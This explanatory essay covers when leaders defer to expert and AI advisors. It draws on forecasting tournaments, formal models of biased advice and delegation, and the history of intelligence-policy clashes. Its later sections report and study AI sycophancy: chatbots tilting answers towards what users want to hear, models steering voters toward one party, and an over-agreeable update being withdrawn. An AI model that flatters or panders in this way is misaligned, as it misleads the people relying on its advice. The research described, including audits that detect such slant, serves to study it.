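# When leaders defer to better analysis, and what that predicts for AI advisors

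## What does it mean for a leader to defer to better analysis?

Presidents, ministers, commanders and chief executives decide on matters that other people have studied more closely than they have. Governments therefore keep intelligence services, economic staffs and scientific offices, and companies hire analysts and consultants. Leaders often set this advice aside, sometimes when it was better than anything they could have worked out alone. AI systems now give advice too, including forecasts of wars and elections, assessments of what a rival will do and recommendations about how to respond. A *leader* here means a person with the authority to make the final decision, and an *AI advisor* means an AI system asked for an assessment, forecast or recommendation relevant to that decision.

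Leaders may ignore AI advisors just as they ignored human experts, or they may follow them because the advice so often turns out right. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) argues for the first prediction that many policies go ahead even though no expert who has considered them honestly supports them, so adding an AI to the experts who object should change little. He also describes how the second could happen gradually. A run of good calls through the late 2020s and early 2030s might build a habit of relying on AI, much as a few bad calls by human experts damaged trust in expertise. He adds that an 11% chance sounds quite natural from a computer, though it would sound falsely precise from a pundit. He still leans towards pessimism, because people with access to a capable chatbot keep posting claims that it would have quickly corrected.

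Fortune (2025) reported a survey by SAP in which 44% of executives said they defer to AI's reasoning over their own insights, and 38% said they trust AI to make business decisions for them. SAP sells business software, and people's accounts of themselves are weak evidence of what they do. People also use "deference" both for adopting an AI's conclusion, as in the first answer, and for letting the AI decide, as in the second.

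### Four things that pass for deference

Suppose a foreign minister expects a ceasefire in a neighbouring country to hold through the winter, and an advisor expects it to collapse.

The advisor tells her something she did not know, that one side has moved artillery back to the line. She adds it to what she already knows and draws her own conclusion, which may still be that the ceasefire will hold. The advisor has *informed* her. Even this takes some trust, since she has not seen the artillery herself.

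Or the advisor argues that earlier ceasefires in the same war broke down within weeks of such a move, and that the commander who ordered it has nothing to gain from waiting. She goes through the reasoning, finds it sound and changes her mind. This counts as *persuasion* because the same argument would have worked just as well in an unsigned note.

In the strict sense, a leader defers when she adopts an advisor's judgment because of who gave it, without being convinced by her own examination of the reasons. She may be unable to tell whether the argument is good, or she may still lean the other way, but she adopts the advisor's view because this advisor has a better record than she has on similar questions.

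A minister might also let the advisor decide whether to evacuate the embassy, without ever forming a view herself. That is *delegating*, because she hands over the choice. Deferring concerns what she believes, so she can easily defer without delegating. For example, she can accept the advisor's forecast in full and still keep the embassy open because she cares about the signal that closing it would send.

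Persuasion, deference and delegation can look identical from outside. In each case, a minister might plan on Monday to keep her staff in place, and yet they leave on Thursday. The cases differ in what protects her if the advice is wrong. If the advisor persuades her, she has at least checked the reasons. If she defers, she has only the advisor's record to go on, and if she delegates, she may never get the chance to notice that something is odd. A leader who insists on being persuaded every time keeps her own check on the advice, but she gets no benefit from an advisor whose reasoning she can't follow. This is likely to happen most where the advisor is furthest ahead of her.

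### How far advice moves a person

Psychologists measure the use of advice with a simple experiment. A participant estimates some quantity, such as the distance between two cities, then sees an advisor's estimate, then gives a final answer. The *weight of advice* is the share of the distance towards the advice that the participant moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

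Say the minister first puts the chance of collapse at 20%. The advisor says 60%, and she settles on 32%. She has moved 12 of the 40 points between their estimates, so the weight is 12/40, or 0.3. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she split the difference, and 1 that she adopted it. The weight can fall outside that range. If she had ended at 70%, it would be 1.25. If the advisor agrees with her first estimate, the formula divides by zero and gives no weight, even though the agreement may have made her much more confident. In experiments, the average weight ranges from about a third to a half, depending on how good the advisor sounds, according to *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*.

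The measure is harder to apply to leaders than to laboratory volunteers because it needs a first estimate recorded before the advice arrives, and leaders seldom write one down. It also tracks belief, which can change without changing what the leader does. If the minister would evacuate only above 50%, moving from 20% to 32% does not change her decision, and a historian with access only to her decisions would conclude that she ignored the warning. Finally, the measure cannot distinguish persuasion from deference, since either could have produced the 0.3.

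### Intelligence estimates and the daily brief

Much of the evidence on how leaders treat expert advice comes from intelligence work. An *intelligence estimate* is a written judgment by intelligence analysts about what is true or likely, with stated confidence. The most formal American kind is the National Intelligence Estimate. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts under the Director of National Intelligence, runs the drafting. Analysts from the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and other agencies argue over the wording, the agency heads approve the text, and an agency that disagrees can include its dissent in the estimate. American analytic standards assign probability ranges to words such as "likely", which means a 55% to 80% chance. Confidence is separate and reflects the quality of the sources and reasoning, so analysts can call an event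 likely but have low confidence in that judgment.

The President's Daily Brief is a quicker, shorter document, a classified collection of brief articles for the president and a few senior officials. The Director of National Intelligence oversees it, CIA analysts have traditionally written much of it, and a briefer often goes through it with the president in person. By convention, neither document recommends a policy. Analysts judge what is happening and what is likely, and the leader decides what to do. An AI advisor has no such convention unless someone imposes one, and it will usually answer if a leader asks what to do.

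### Judging the advisor before the outcome

*Superior analysis* means advice that is more accurate on average than the leader's own judgment, as shown by a record available before the decision. The record must predate the decision to exclude hindsight. Suppose an advisor puts the chance that a ceasefire will collapse at 60%, a minister puts it at 20%, and the ceasefire holds. The minister looks vindicated, but events that a perfectly calibrated advisor gives a 60% chance still fail to happen 40% of the time. Hindsight also distorts which cases get studied, because investigators look for ignored warnings after a disaster but seldom examine false alarms that a leader rightly ignored. And since a leader can't know the outcome when she decides, she can judge the advisor only by earlier questions, preferably a large number of them.

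AI systems now have a record of that sort. Metaculus, a website where people and programs submit probabilities for future events, runs a seasonal contest called the Metaculus Cup. In September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The questions covered politics, economics and health (Momčilović, 2026, *Istorijski poraz čovečanstva*). Two months earlier, Metaculus forecasters had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that round, according to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. One win doesn't show that the 15% estimate was wrong, and it is also weak evidence of the AI's skill, because a Cup has about fifty questions and luck plays a large part. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company and has no obvious reason to play the results down, compares such tournaments to exhibition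 matches in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

A stricter test compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score in each round. Zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Round | Bot team's score against professionals | Statistically significant? |
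|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The two teams were statistically tied in the summer. If they were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 94% of the time (p = 0.935). When Wilson ranked everyone individually, professionals still held the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten the season before.

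ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. It compares AI systems with *superforecasters*, the small group of unusually accurate forecasters whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified in his research. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, explains that an infallible oracle would score 100 and someone who answered 50% to every question would score 50. Superforecasters score 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8, and ordinary people 62.8. However, the humans answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different ones later, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. The institute therefore includes "likely" in its title, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*.

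Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* rejects the conclusion. Good Judgment sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has a stake, but its complaint has substance. It argues that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves. Such an AI could not do what Good Judgment's forecasters did when they kept their forecast unchanged through a burst of news about the Federal Reserve and proved right. Good Judgment also reports that language models have not equalled its forecasters in client work, though it admits the sample is small. Finally, it says that Metaculus professionals have beaten the bots "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest, which fits the results up to the middle of 2025 but not those of either round in 2026.

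The definition of superior analysis requires the advisor to be better than the leader, which is a lower standard than matching the best human forecasters. Heads of government usually do not record numerical forecasts, so nobody can compare them with an advisor directly. Harford recounts earlier research by Tetlock that gives a hint, in which specialists in politics and economics did barely better than chance. If most leaders forecast about as well as those specialists did, the best AI systems already outperform them on tournament-style questions.

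This record belongs to particular systems, however, not to AI in general. A team of all 274 bots in the summer round scored −12.08 against the professionals, far behind the team of ten. Language models without special tuning score a little over 61 on ForecastBench, slightly below ordinary people. Alexander estimated that, as of November 2026, these models were about six months behind the specialised systems, so the gap may close soon. Until it does, a minister who consults a general chatbot is using a weaker forecaster than the system that won the Cup.

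People still dispute whether AI will become much better than the best human forecasters. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans on geopolitical events, because so much of the remaining error comes from chance, which no forecaster can remove. If they are right, AI will mainly lower the price of a forecast. Alexander got a researched forecast in five minutes for $8, while a human team would have taken weeks and charged tens of thousands of dollars.

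### From short forecasts to strategy

Forecasting tournaments need questions that someone can settle soon and without argument. The 297 questions in the spring 2026 Metaculus round all resolved between January and May. A leader's questions are seldom like that. She may want to know what will happen over several years *if* she sends peacekeepers. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that the Forecasting Research Institute had tested AI on such conditional questions about a year earlier, and the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. The specialists he interviewed believed that AI had improved since then but still trailed the top superforecasters.

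Even a perfect answer to a conditional question can mislead. In an invented example, half of 100 crises are severe and half are mild, and governments send peacekeepers to 40 of the severe ones and 10 of the mild ones. Peacekeepers lower the risk of war by ten points, from 60% to 50% in severe crises and from 20% to 10% in mild ones. Yet war follows in 21 of the 50 crises with peacekeepers (42%) and only 14 of the 50 without (28%), because most of the peacekeepers went to severe crises. A forecaster who knew only whether peacekeepers had gone in would be correct to give those percentages, but a leader who read them as advice would wrongly keep peacekeepers at home. She needs to know the causal effect of sending them, which forecasting tournaments do not score because nobody can run the same crisis twice. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying to get round this problem with *Freeciv*,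 a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and play on.

A single probability also leaves out much of what a decision requires. De Neufville points out that decision-makers need to know why an outcome is likely and what would make it less likely. If the minister is given only the 60% figure, she has a reason to defer but no explanation that could persuade her. Harford adds that leaders benefit from working through scenarios with experts, and that they lose this benefit if they only receive the final number.

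Alexander asked two specialised AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. His own movement had put money and energy into this cause. One forecaster gave it a 1% chance and the other 2.2%. He rejected both estimates, arguing that such systems hadn't yet proved themselves on questions of this kind. He had some grounds for this, because human and AI superforecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and it solved one by November. But he also wanted the treaty, and he conceded in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that he had rejected the machines the first time they seriously challenged his worldview. A leader who wanted to dismiss an unwelcome estimate could give the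 same reason.

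## When should a rational leader follow a better-informed advisor?

Alexander had a respectable reason for rejecting a forecast he disliked, and most leaders will be able to find one too. To tell a good reason from an excuse, we need to know how far a leader with no preference about the answer would have shifted toward the advisor's view. We can use statistics to work this out when the advisor reports what he thinks. Economists and political scientists have spent more than forty years studying advisors who want a particular outcome.

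### The best weight on advice

Suppose a minister must judge how many weeks a besieged city can hold out. Her estimates typically miss by L weeks and her advisor's by A weeks, and their errors are unrelated. ("Typically" here means the square root of the average squared error.) The advisor may also be biased, perhaps because he wants a relief operation. She doesn't know the direction or size of his bias, and B is the typical size of the biases she thinks possible.

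If she gives the advice weight w, her final estimate is (1 − w) times her own plus w times his. Because the errors are unrelated, her expected squared error is

(1 − w)²L² + w²(A² + B²)

Raising w shrinks the part of the error that comes from her and enlarges the part that comes from him. The total is smallest where the two effects balance, at (1 − w)L² = w(A² + B²), which gives

w = L² / (L² + A² + B²)

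If L = 10, A = 5, and the leader has no doubt about slant, then B = 0 and the best weight on the advisor's estimate is 100/125, or 0.8. Even though the advisor is twice as accurate as she is, she should leave a fifth of the weight on her own estimate, because her errors will sometimes cancel his. If she thinks his slant could easily be 10 weeks, then B = 10 and the best weight on his estimate falls to 100/225, or 0.44.

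| Weight she gives the advice | Her typical error if B = 0 | Her typical error if B = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignores it) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.33 | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| 0.44 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| 0.8 | 4.5 | 9.2 |
| 1 (adopts it) | 5.0 | 11.2 |

In the laboratory, psychologists find that people give advice an average weight of about a third to a half. Those weights would be serious neglect in the middle column but close to ideal in the right-hand column, so nobody can tell from the weight alone whether a leader is neglecting advice. Adopting the advice outright does her very little harm if the advisor has no slant, but if he might have a large one, it leaves her worse off than if she had never asked.

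With B = 10, the advisor's total error is 11.2 weeks, so he is less accurate than the leader, whose error is 10. With B = 6, his total error is only 7.8 weeks, but the best weight on his estimate still falls from 0.8 to 0.62. Doubt about an advisor's loyalty can therefore justify giving his estimate less weight even when he is more accurate than the leader.

Suspected bias should become a weaker reason for rejecting an advisor's analysis over time. If he leans the same way on every question, his record will show it, and the leader can correct for it. A leader who still complains of bias after a hundred estimates ought to be able to say in which direction they erred. The exception is an advisor who is unbiased on routine questions but biased on the one that matters to him, since the bias would not appear in his record.

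The formula also assumes that the two errors are unrelated, but they are often related because ministers and analysts read the same cables. If the correlation between their errors is r, and B = 0, the best weight becomes (L² − rLA) / (L² + A² − 2rLA). With L = 10 and A = 5, a correlation of 0.5 makes this weight exactly 1, so the minister's own estimate adds nothing. A leader who has met the enemy commander therefore has some reason to hold back from full deference, and much more than a leader who knows only what was in the briefing.

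### Why a biased expert gives vague advice

So far we have treated the advisor's slant as fixed. But an advisor who wants a particular outcome will choose his words according to how he expects the leader to interpret them. Crawford and Sobel (1982) built the standard model of this in *Strategic Information Transmission*. An expert knows something the leader doesn't and sends her a message before she acts. He can say anything without penalty, and she can't check whether it is true. Both know exactly how their aims differ.

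In the simplest version, a crisis calls for between 0 and 1,000 troops, with every number equally likely. Only the general knows the number. The minister wants to send exactly that many, while the general always wants to send 200 more. If the minister believed the general's figure, he would add 200 to it. If she expected that and subtracted 200, he would add 400, and so on, so she can't trust any exact figure he gives.

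Crawford and Sobel proved that the expert will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. (*Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) fixed errors in the proof, but the theorem stands.) With a bias of 200 there are two ranges, "under 100" and "over 100". The minister answers the first message with 50 troops and the second with 550, the middle of each range. The boundary falls at 100 because a general who knows that the crisis calls for 100 troops wants 300, which is equally far from 50 and 550. If the crisis calls for 60, he wants 260 and truthfully reports "under 100", because 50 is closer to 260 than 550 is. The vague messages keep him honest because they leave him no way to exaggerate by a smaller amount.

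We can compare outcomes by measuring troops in thousands, which makes the bias 0.2, and counting the minister's loss as the square of her error. If she ignores the general, she sends 500 troops every time, and her expected loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If she listens, it is (0.1³ + 0.9³)/12, or about 0.061. His advice removes only about a quarter of her expected loss, even though he knows the exact answer. She may not get even that benefit, because there is always another equilibrium in which she expects nothing useful from him and he has no reason to say anything useful.

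### When handing over the decision is better than asking

The minister could also let the general decide. He would send 200 too many every time, for a loss of 0.2², or 0.04, which is better than she can do by asking him. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that this holds quite generally, as long as the conflict of aims is not too large relative to the leader's uncertainty. By delegating she accepts his bias in full, but she gets a decision that uses everything he knows. The troop example gives these losses for different biases:

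| General's bias | Minister decides alone | Minister asks, then decides | General decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.20 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.27 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.073 |
| 0.35 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.123 |

Once the advisor's bias reaches 0.25, the advisor's messages carry no useful information, so the minister gains nothing by asking. Delegation still helps a little until the bias reaches about 0.29, and after that the minister should decide alone.

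Dessein also found that when a leader lets an expert decide, keeping a veto usually makes the leader worse off unless their conflict of interest is extreme. An advisor who expects a veto will propose whatever gets past it, so his proposal reveals less of what he knows.

The argument for delegation has two limits. First, it depends on the decision having many possible answers, as the troop decision does, because vague advice then leads to worse decisions. If the minister is only choosing whether to evacuate an embassy, and would follow the recommendation whatever it was, asking for advice and delegating produce the same result. Second, she has to know how biased the general is. If his bias is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.6, her average loss from delegating is 0.18, more than twice her loss from ignoring him.

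### Like-minded advisors and yes-men

Calvert (1985), in *The Value of Biased Information*, showed that a perfectly rational leader might surround herself with people who think as she does, even if friendly advice is no easier to get and she takes no pleasure in it. Leaders are often criticised for doing this.

Suppose a minister is considering 100 proposed military operations, of which 80 are sound and 20 are bad, and she can't tell which. Without advice, she approves them all and makes 20 mistakes. She can consult one of two advisors, who see the same evidence but answer only yes or no. The neutral advisor objects at any sign of trouble, so he objects to 16 bad operations and 24 sound ones. An operation he objects to is still more likely to be sound than bad, so she approves it anyway. The other advisor is a hawk, who likes military operations as much as she does and objects only when the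 signs of trouble are very strong. He objects to 8 bad operations and 4 sound ones. When he objects, the odds are two to one that the operation is bad, so she cancels it. She now makes 16 mistakes, approving 12 bad operations and cancelling 4 sound ones.

Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied this to foreign policy. She thought a biased advisor's unexpected objection would matter most to leaders who will have to answer for their mistakes. So a historian who finds a cabinet full of hawks can't infer motivated reasoning (judging evidence by standards that shift with the conclusion one wants) from this alone. However, the hawk's advantage over a neutral advisor depends on advisors answering only yes or no. If the neutral advisor could also say how strong the signs were, the minister would learn everything the hawk could tell her and more.

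The hawk in this example also gets his evidence without effort. Che and Kartik (2007), in *Opinions as Incentives*, considered advisors who have to work for their evidence. These advisors want the same things as the leader but start with different opinions about the facts. An advisor who disagrees with her has more reason to look for evidence, but he also holds back more of what he finds. Che and Kartik concluded that, on balance, the leader should pick someone who disagrees with her at least a little.

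Hiring a loyalist alongside the expert does not always help either. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, model a leader who can consult a well-informed but biased advisor, a less informed one closer to her views, or both. Each advisor sees a rough signal of the truth and reports it as high or low. A biased advisor will report honestly only if a lie would push the leader further past his own goal than the truth leaves her short of it, so his bias must be no more than half the distance his report moves her. In the model, the truth lies between 0 and 1. If the leader consults only the informed advisor, his report moves her by 1/4, and he stays honest up to a bias of 1/8. If she adds a second advisor who knows nearly as much, each report moves her by only about 1/5, and the limit drops to about 1/10. An expert with a bias of 0.11 then has a reason to lie,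 although he would have told her the truth if she had consulted him alone.

The leader's best policy therefore depends on how biased the expert is. She consults both advisors when the bias is small, only the expert when it is larger, because dropping the loyalist keeps the expert honest, and only the loyalist when it is larger still. Migrow and his co-authors use this to explain why new leaders whose politics differ sharply from their predecessors' dismiss competent officials. They also cite work by Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin on dictators, who have a further reason to prefer loyalty, because a competent advisor is better placed to betray them.

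All these advisors care about the decision. Canice Prendergast's 1993 article *A Theory of "Yes Men"* is about subordinates who care only about how the boss will judge them. The manager in his model can't observe whether a report is right, so she compares it with what she has found out herself and rewards a match. The subordinate has some idea of what she has found, so he shades his report towards it. This can happen even if the manager isn't vain. She could get honest reports by paying him the same whatever he says, but then he would have no reason to work hard at finding the answer.

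Say an analyst believes the besieged city can last 30 weeks, correctly guesses that the minister thinks 10, and reports 20. The minister gives the report a weight of 0.8, which would be right for an honest advisor, and ends at 18. An honest report would have brought her to 26. She has in effect counted her own opinion twice. Prendergast's reasoning implies that yes-men will be rarest where events soon show who was right, as in weather forecasting, and most common where the boss's opinion is the only available test, as with much advice on long-term strategy.

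### The right to decide and control over the decision

A leader can keep every formal power and still decide very little. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over decisions. They observed that a country's president has real authority over only a few of the executive branch's decisions.

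In their model, a leader and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. She succeeds with probability p and he succeeds with probability q, and each can raise the chance by putting in more effort. If she succeeds, she picks her own favourite. If only he succeeds, he proposes *his* favourite and she approves it, since picking blindly could turn out much worse. His favourite is worth on average a share *a* of what hers would be. Counting her own best project as 1, her expected gain before the cost of her effort is

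p + (1 − p) × q × a

Suppose p = 0.3, q = 0.9 and a = 0.8. She gains 0.804 on average, and he determines the outcome 63% of the time, although she signs every decision. She would gain 1 − qa, or 0.28, from learning the answer herself. If he improves to q = 0.99 and his aims move closer to hers, with a = 0.95, that gain falls to 0.06. The better and more loyal the advisor, whether human or AI, the less reason she has to study the question, and real authority passes to the advisor without anyone intending it.

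Overload and urgency have a similar effect because they make it harder for her to study anything. Aghion and Tirole see a benefit in this as well as a drawback. A subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so a leader who interferes less gets more initiative from him. But in their model, a subordinate whose aims are far from hers will also withhold information that would help her check his proposals, because an informed boss might choose something else.

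### An AI that is built to please

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) adapts this kind of model to chatbots. The AI in the model has more information than the user about some fact that matters to the user. Its two objectives are to be accurate and to leave the user feeling that things are going well, so it tilts its answers towards what the user would like to believe.

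A sophisticated user expects the tilt and corrects for the predictable part. She still learns less than she could, because the AI's answers also respond less to the facts, and she can't recover information they never contained. A naive user mistakes the tilt for information, so her wishes shape her beliefs about the facts, and the beliefs of people with different politics diverge. Egorov and Sonin found that sophistication can make the messages themselves worse even as it improves how users read them, so it is not a complete defence. Users who already know a lot get less tilted answers.

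The most surprising result in *Will Talking Politics with AI Unite or Divide Us?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) concerns echo chambers. In the model, distortion is mildest when a user both believes something and wants it to be true, presumably because the AI has little to gain by pushing her further. Distortion is worse when her beliefs and wishes diverge. The paper describes people who are torn between what they think is right and what they would prefer to be right, and Egorov suggests that these are probably the people most likely to consult an AI. A president who wants his offensive to succeed but has begun to suspect that it won't is in that position.

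The model shows what would follow from a mixed objective, but not how strong the tilt is in real systems. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Schwardmann, 2026) offers some evidence from an experiment with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of decision. The AI flattered people and favoured considerations that supported their initial leanings. Even so, its advice moved them *away* from those leanings on average, which most of the experts surveyed had not predicted. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect. For these participants, the information in the advice outweighed the tilt. They had much less at stake than a president does, and no staff prepared the question for them.

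### Where the models stop fitting AI

Crawford and Sobel's minister knows that her general wants 200 extra troops. A leader has no equivalent figure for an AI advisor's bias, and the advisor's maker may not know it either. During Japan's election of February 2026, five AI models from three companies overwhelmingly steered voter profiles with left-leaning positions to the Japanese Communist Party. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) reports that researchers traced this to the sources the models could access, so it could have happened without any company wanting it. A voter who compared the five models would have taken their agreement for confirmation.

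Forecasting tournaments supply only part of the missing figure. They measure how far off an AI's forecasts are on questions that give no hint of what the asker hopes to hear, whereas a leader usually gives plenty of hints. She can therefore learn a good deal about A from the tournament record but much less about B, and the best weight for her to give the AI's advice could be well below what its score suggests.

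The models also treat the advisor as a single person with stable aims, whereas an AI advisor comes from a company that can alter it at any time. The company may not care how many troops a minister sends, but it does care whether she regulates AI or renews its contract. A sensible leader would therefore weigh the system's advice differently on troops than on regulation or the contract. Commercial pressure can also reward an advisor for agreeing with the leader on any question, as Prendergast's yes-men are rewarded. *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* recounts how OpenAI withdrew an over-agreeable update and said it would rely less on users' short-term feedback. Because such updates change the advisor, the track record of last year's version may not apply to this year's.

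A leader can ask an AI the same question hundreds of times in fresh conversations, but she can get a human advisor's honest opinion only once, because the second time he knows what she thought of his first answer. Averaging the AI's answers reduces the part of its error that varies from one answer to the next. If all of the error measured by A = 5 varied in this way, averaging 25 answers would cut A to 1. But with B = 10, the best weight on the AI's advice would rise only from 0.44 to 0.50, because averaging doesn't remove a slant that every answer shares.

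She has to change the question to find the slant. Egorov and Sonin point out that one can vary a user's stated wishes and stated beliefs separately and see how the answers change, which shows how closely the AI tracks the facts even when nobody can vary the facts. *AI Pandering (2026)* describes a similar audit, in which language models posed as people with various political views and questioned ChatGPT and Grok. A minister's staff could do the same in an afternoon, asking about the siege once as officials who favour a relief operation and once as officials who oppose it. If the estimate moves from 30 weeks to 12, they have learned that B fits its estimate to the views of whoever is asking, which no human advisor would have let them find out.

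A leader who has already made up her mind can also ask an AI repeatedly and keep the answer she likes best. If the AI endorses a bad plan in 30% of fresh conversations, she has a 97% chance of getting at least one endorsement in ten tries.

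## Why do leaders and intelligence analysts clash?

In the models so far, the leader wants only her advisor's help in making a good decision. A real president also has to win support for the decision, keep thousands of officials working on it, and keep believing in it when losses mount. Political scientists who study intelligence trace much of the conflict between leaders and analysts to these other needs. They draw mostly on American wars and crises, and they disagree about how much the analysts are to blame.

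### Leaders want confidence and analysts bring doubt

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who had examined failed estimates for the CIA, argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the jobs of leader and intelligence analyst guarantee conflict, whoever holds them. In his account, a leader has to sell her policy to voters, legislators and allies, and the easiest policy to sell is one that looks better than the alternatives in every way. She also has to feel comfortable with her choice, so she comes to believe her own claim that the policy requires no painful trade-off. When Americans argued about banning nuclear tests during the Cold War, supporters who feared the fallout also believed that a ban would be good for national security. Opponents who thought a ban would weaken the country came to believe that the fallout was harmless.

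The facts seldom all favour one policy. Suppose five unrelated considerations bear on whether to start a war, and each is equally likely to count for or against it. If at least three favour war, the chance that all five do is only one in sixteen. So even when a war is a good idea on balance, an analyst who studies each consideration separately will usually report that one or two count against it. That report makes the policy harder to defend, though the analyst may have nothing against it.

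Jervis's explanation predicts that even good news can be unwelcome. For example, the CIA told Lyndon Johnson that other countries would not fall to communism if South Vietnam did, which undercut his reason for fighting there. The explanation also predicts that leaders will often like better analysis less, because careful analysts admit more uncertainty. Leaders are likely to appreciate admitted uncertainty only when an estimate contradicts their policy, because it gives them a reason to discount the estimate.

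Confidence has practical value too. Officials who sense that the president doubts a plan may put less effort into it, which makes it more likely to fail. Allies who learn that she has a fallback plan may stop supporting the main one. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, once told a scholar that presidents need confidence rather than warnings.

A leader may even have good personal reasons to continue a policy that her country should abandon. Suppose a president would lose 10 units of whatever she cares about by admitting failure now, 11 by fighting on and losing, and nothing by winning. She does better by fighting on if the chance of winning is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. If the country would lose 10 by stopping, 30 by fighting on and losing, and nothing by winning, it should continue only if the chance is above 67%. An analyst could convince her that the chance is 30%, and she would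 still do better personally by fighting on.

Jervis also thought that advice can matter only during a short period, after a leader has begun to care about a problem and before she has made up her mind. Earlier, she is busy with something else. Later, she uses new information to decide how to carry out her policy rather than whether to.

### Who makes the mistakes?

More than thirty years earlier, Betts (1978) argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* that the worst intelligence failures came mainly from leaders' psychology, not from analysts who missed the relevant data, and that leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. If so, reorganising the agencies will not help much. Betts also doubted other popular remedies, such as appointing a devil's advocate or having several advisors argue in front of the leader. These take time that leaders don't have. During his brief time as a junior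 member of the National Security Council staff, even he couldn't read all the analysis relevant to his job. A leader who isn't an expert will also struggle to judge between experts who disagree.

Critics called this the "no-fault" school because it seemed to excuse the agencies. Eliot Cohen and Ariel Levite argued that better collection and methods can produce better warnings. In their view, leaders may ignore estimates because the estimates are late, vague or irrelevant, and should ignore fewer of them as they improve. Betts's view implies that leaders would still ignore many of them.

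Nobody has the data to settle this because, as Jervis pointed out, researchers mostly study disasters. Warnings can also look wrong because they worked. For example, if analysts predict an attack and the leader mobilises, the enemy may call it off.

Even a complete record might not be enough to judge an advisor, because his average accuracy has to be weighed against the harm done by his particular errors. Betts repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Every year colleagues came to him with predictions of war, and he told them there would be none. "I was only wrong twice," he is supposed to have said. He was right more than 95% of the time, but a government that relied on him would have been unprepared for both world wars.

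### Leaders who do their own analysis

Stephen Marrin, a former CIA analyst, argues that leaders and analysts can clash without hostility on either side. Leaders and their staffs assess the situation themselves, so an intelligence estimate repeats a step they have already taken. They gain little from an estimate that matches their own interpretation, and they prefer their own when the two differ. They must also decide which risks are worth taking and which allies matter most, judgments that an estimate can't settle. Marrin's argument implies that analysts will have the least influence on the subjects a leader knows and cares about most.

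Paul Wolfowitz, a former Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, described his work this way. He thought that policymakers must in effect become "the senior analyst on their core accounts", according to Davis in *Paul Wolfowitz on Intel*. Leaders may also know things that their analysts don't, because they talk privately to foreign leaders and know their own secret plans. Ford (1993), in *Estimative Intelligence*, notes that American moves are part of the situation that American estimators are trying to forecast, yet the estimators often don't know about the most sensitive ones.

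Jervis went further in defending leaders. An estimate of a foreign dictator's intentions rests partly on reports about him and partly on general beliefs about how dictators behave. An analyst has no special authority on the general beliefs, so a president who holds different ones can reasonably reach a different conclusion from the same reports. Jervis thought a president could fairly ask about an analyst's broad outlook on the world, but not about which party the analyst votes for.

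Leaders and analysts may also pay attention to different evidence. Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *Knowing the Adversary* (2014), examined how British officials judged Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s and how American officials later judged the Soviet Union's. Leaders relied on vivid impressions, especially from meeting the other side's leaders, and interpreted them based on what they already believed. Intelligence services relied on military capabilities, because that is what they know how to measure. Yarhi-Milo calls this selective attention. It implies that a president and her analysts can disagree for years in good faith, and that neither will persuade the other by presenting more of the evidence they already rely on.

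Erik Dahl's *Why Won't They Listen?* (2013) examines when leaders listen to warnings by comparing the surprise at Pearl Harbor with the American victory at Midway six months later. It concludes that commanders act on a warning if it is specific and they already take the threat seriously and trust the people warning them. General warnings that war is coming have much less effect, however many there are.

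But specific warnings tend to come late, and if Jervis is right, the leader has probably committed to a plan by then. The two views are compatible if we consider what the warning is about. At Midway, the American commander learned from intelligence what the enemy planned to do, and he could use it without giving up his own plan. When the warning is that the leader's own plan will fail, it also has to overcome her commitment to that plan, and precise information from a trusted source may not be enough.

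### When leaders press analysts for support

A leader who dislikes an estimate can ignore it or try to change it. *Neglect* means not reading an estimate, not believing it or not acting on it. Rovner (2008), in *Intelligence-Policy Relations and the Problem of Politicization*, also counts using only the helpful parts as neglect. *Politicization* is pressure or selection that makes estimates fit the policy a leader has chosen. Rovner calls it direct when leaders intervene to change particular conclusions, rewarding analysts who cooperate and threatening those who don't, and indirect when leaders only signal what they hope to read.

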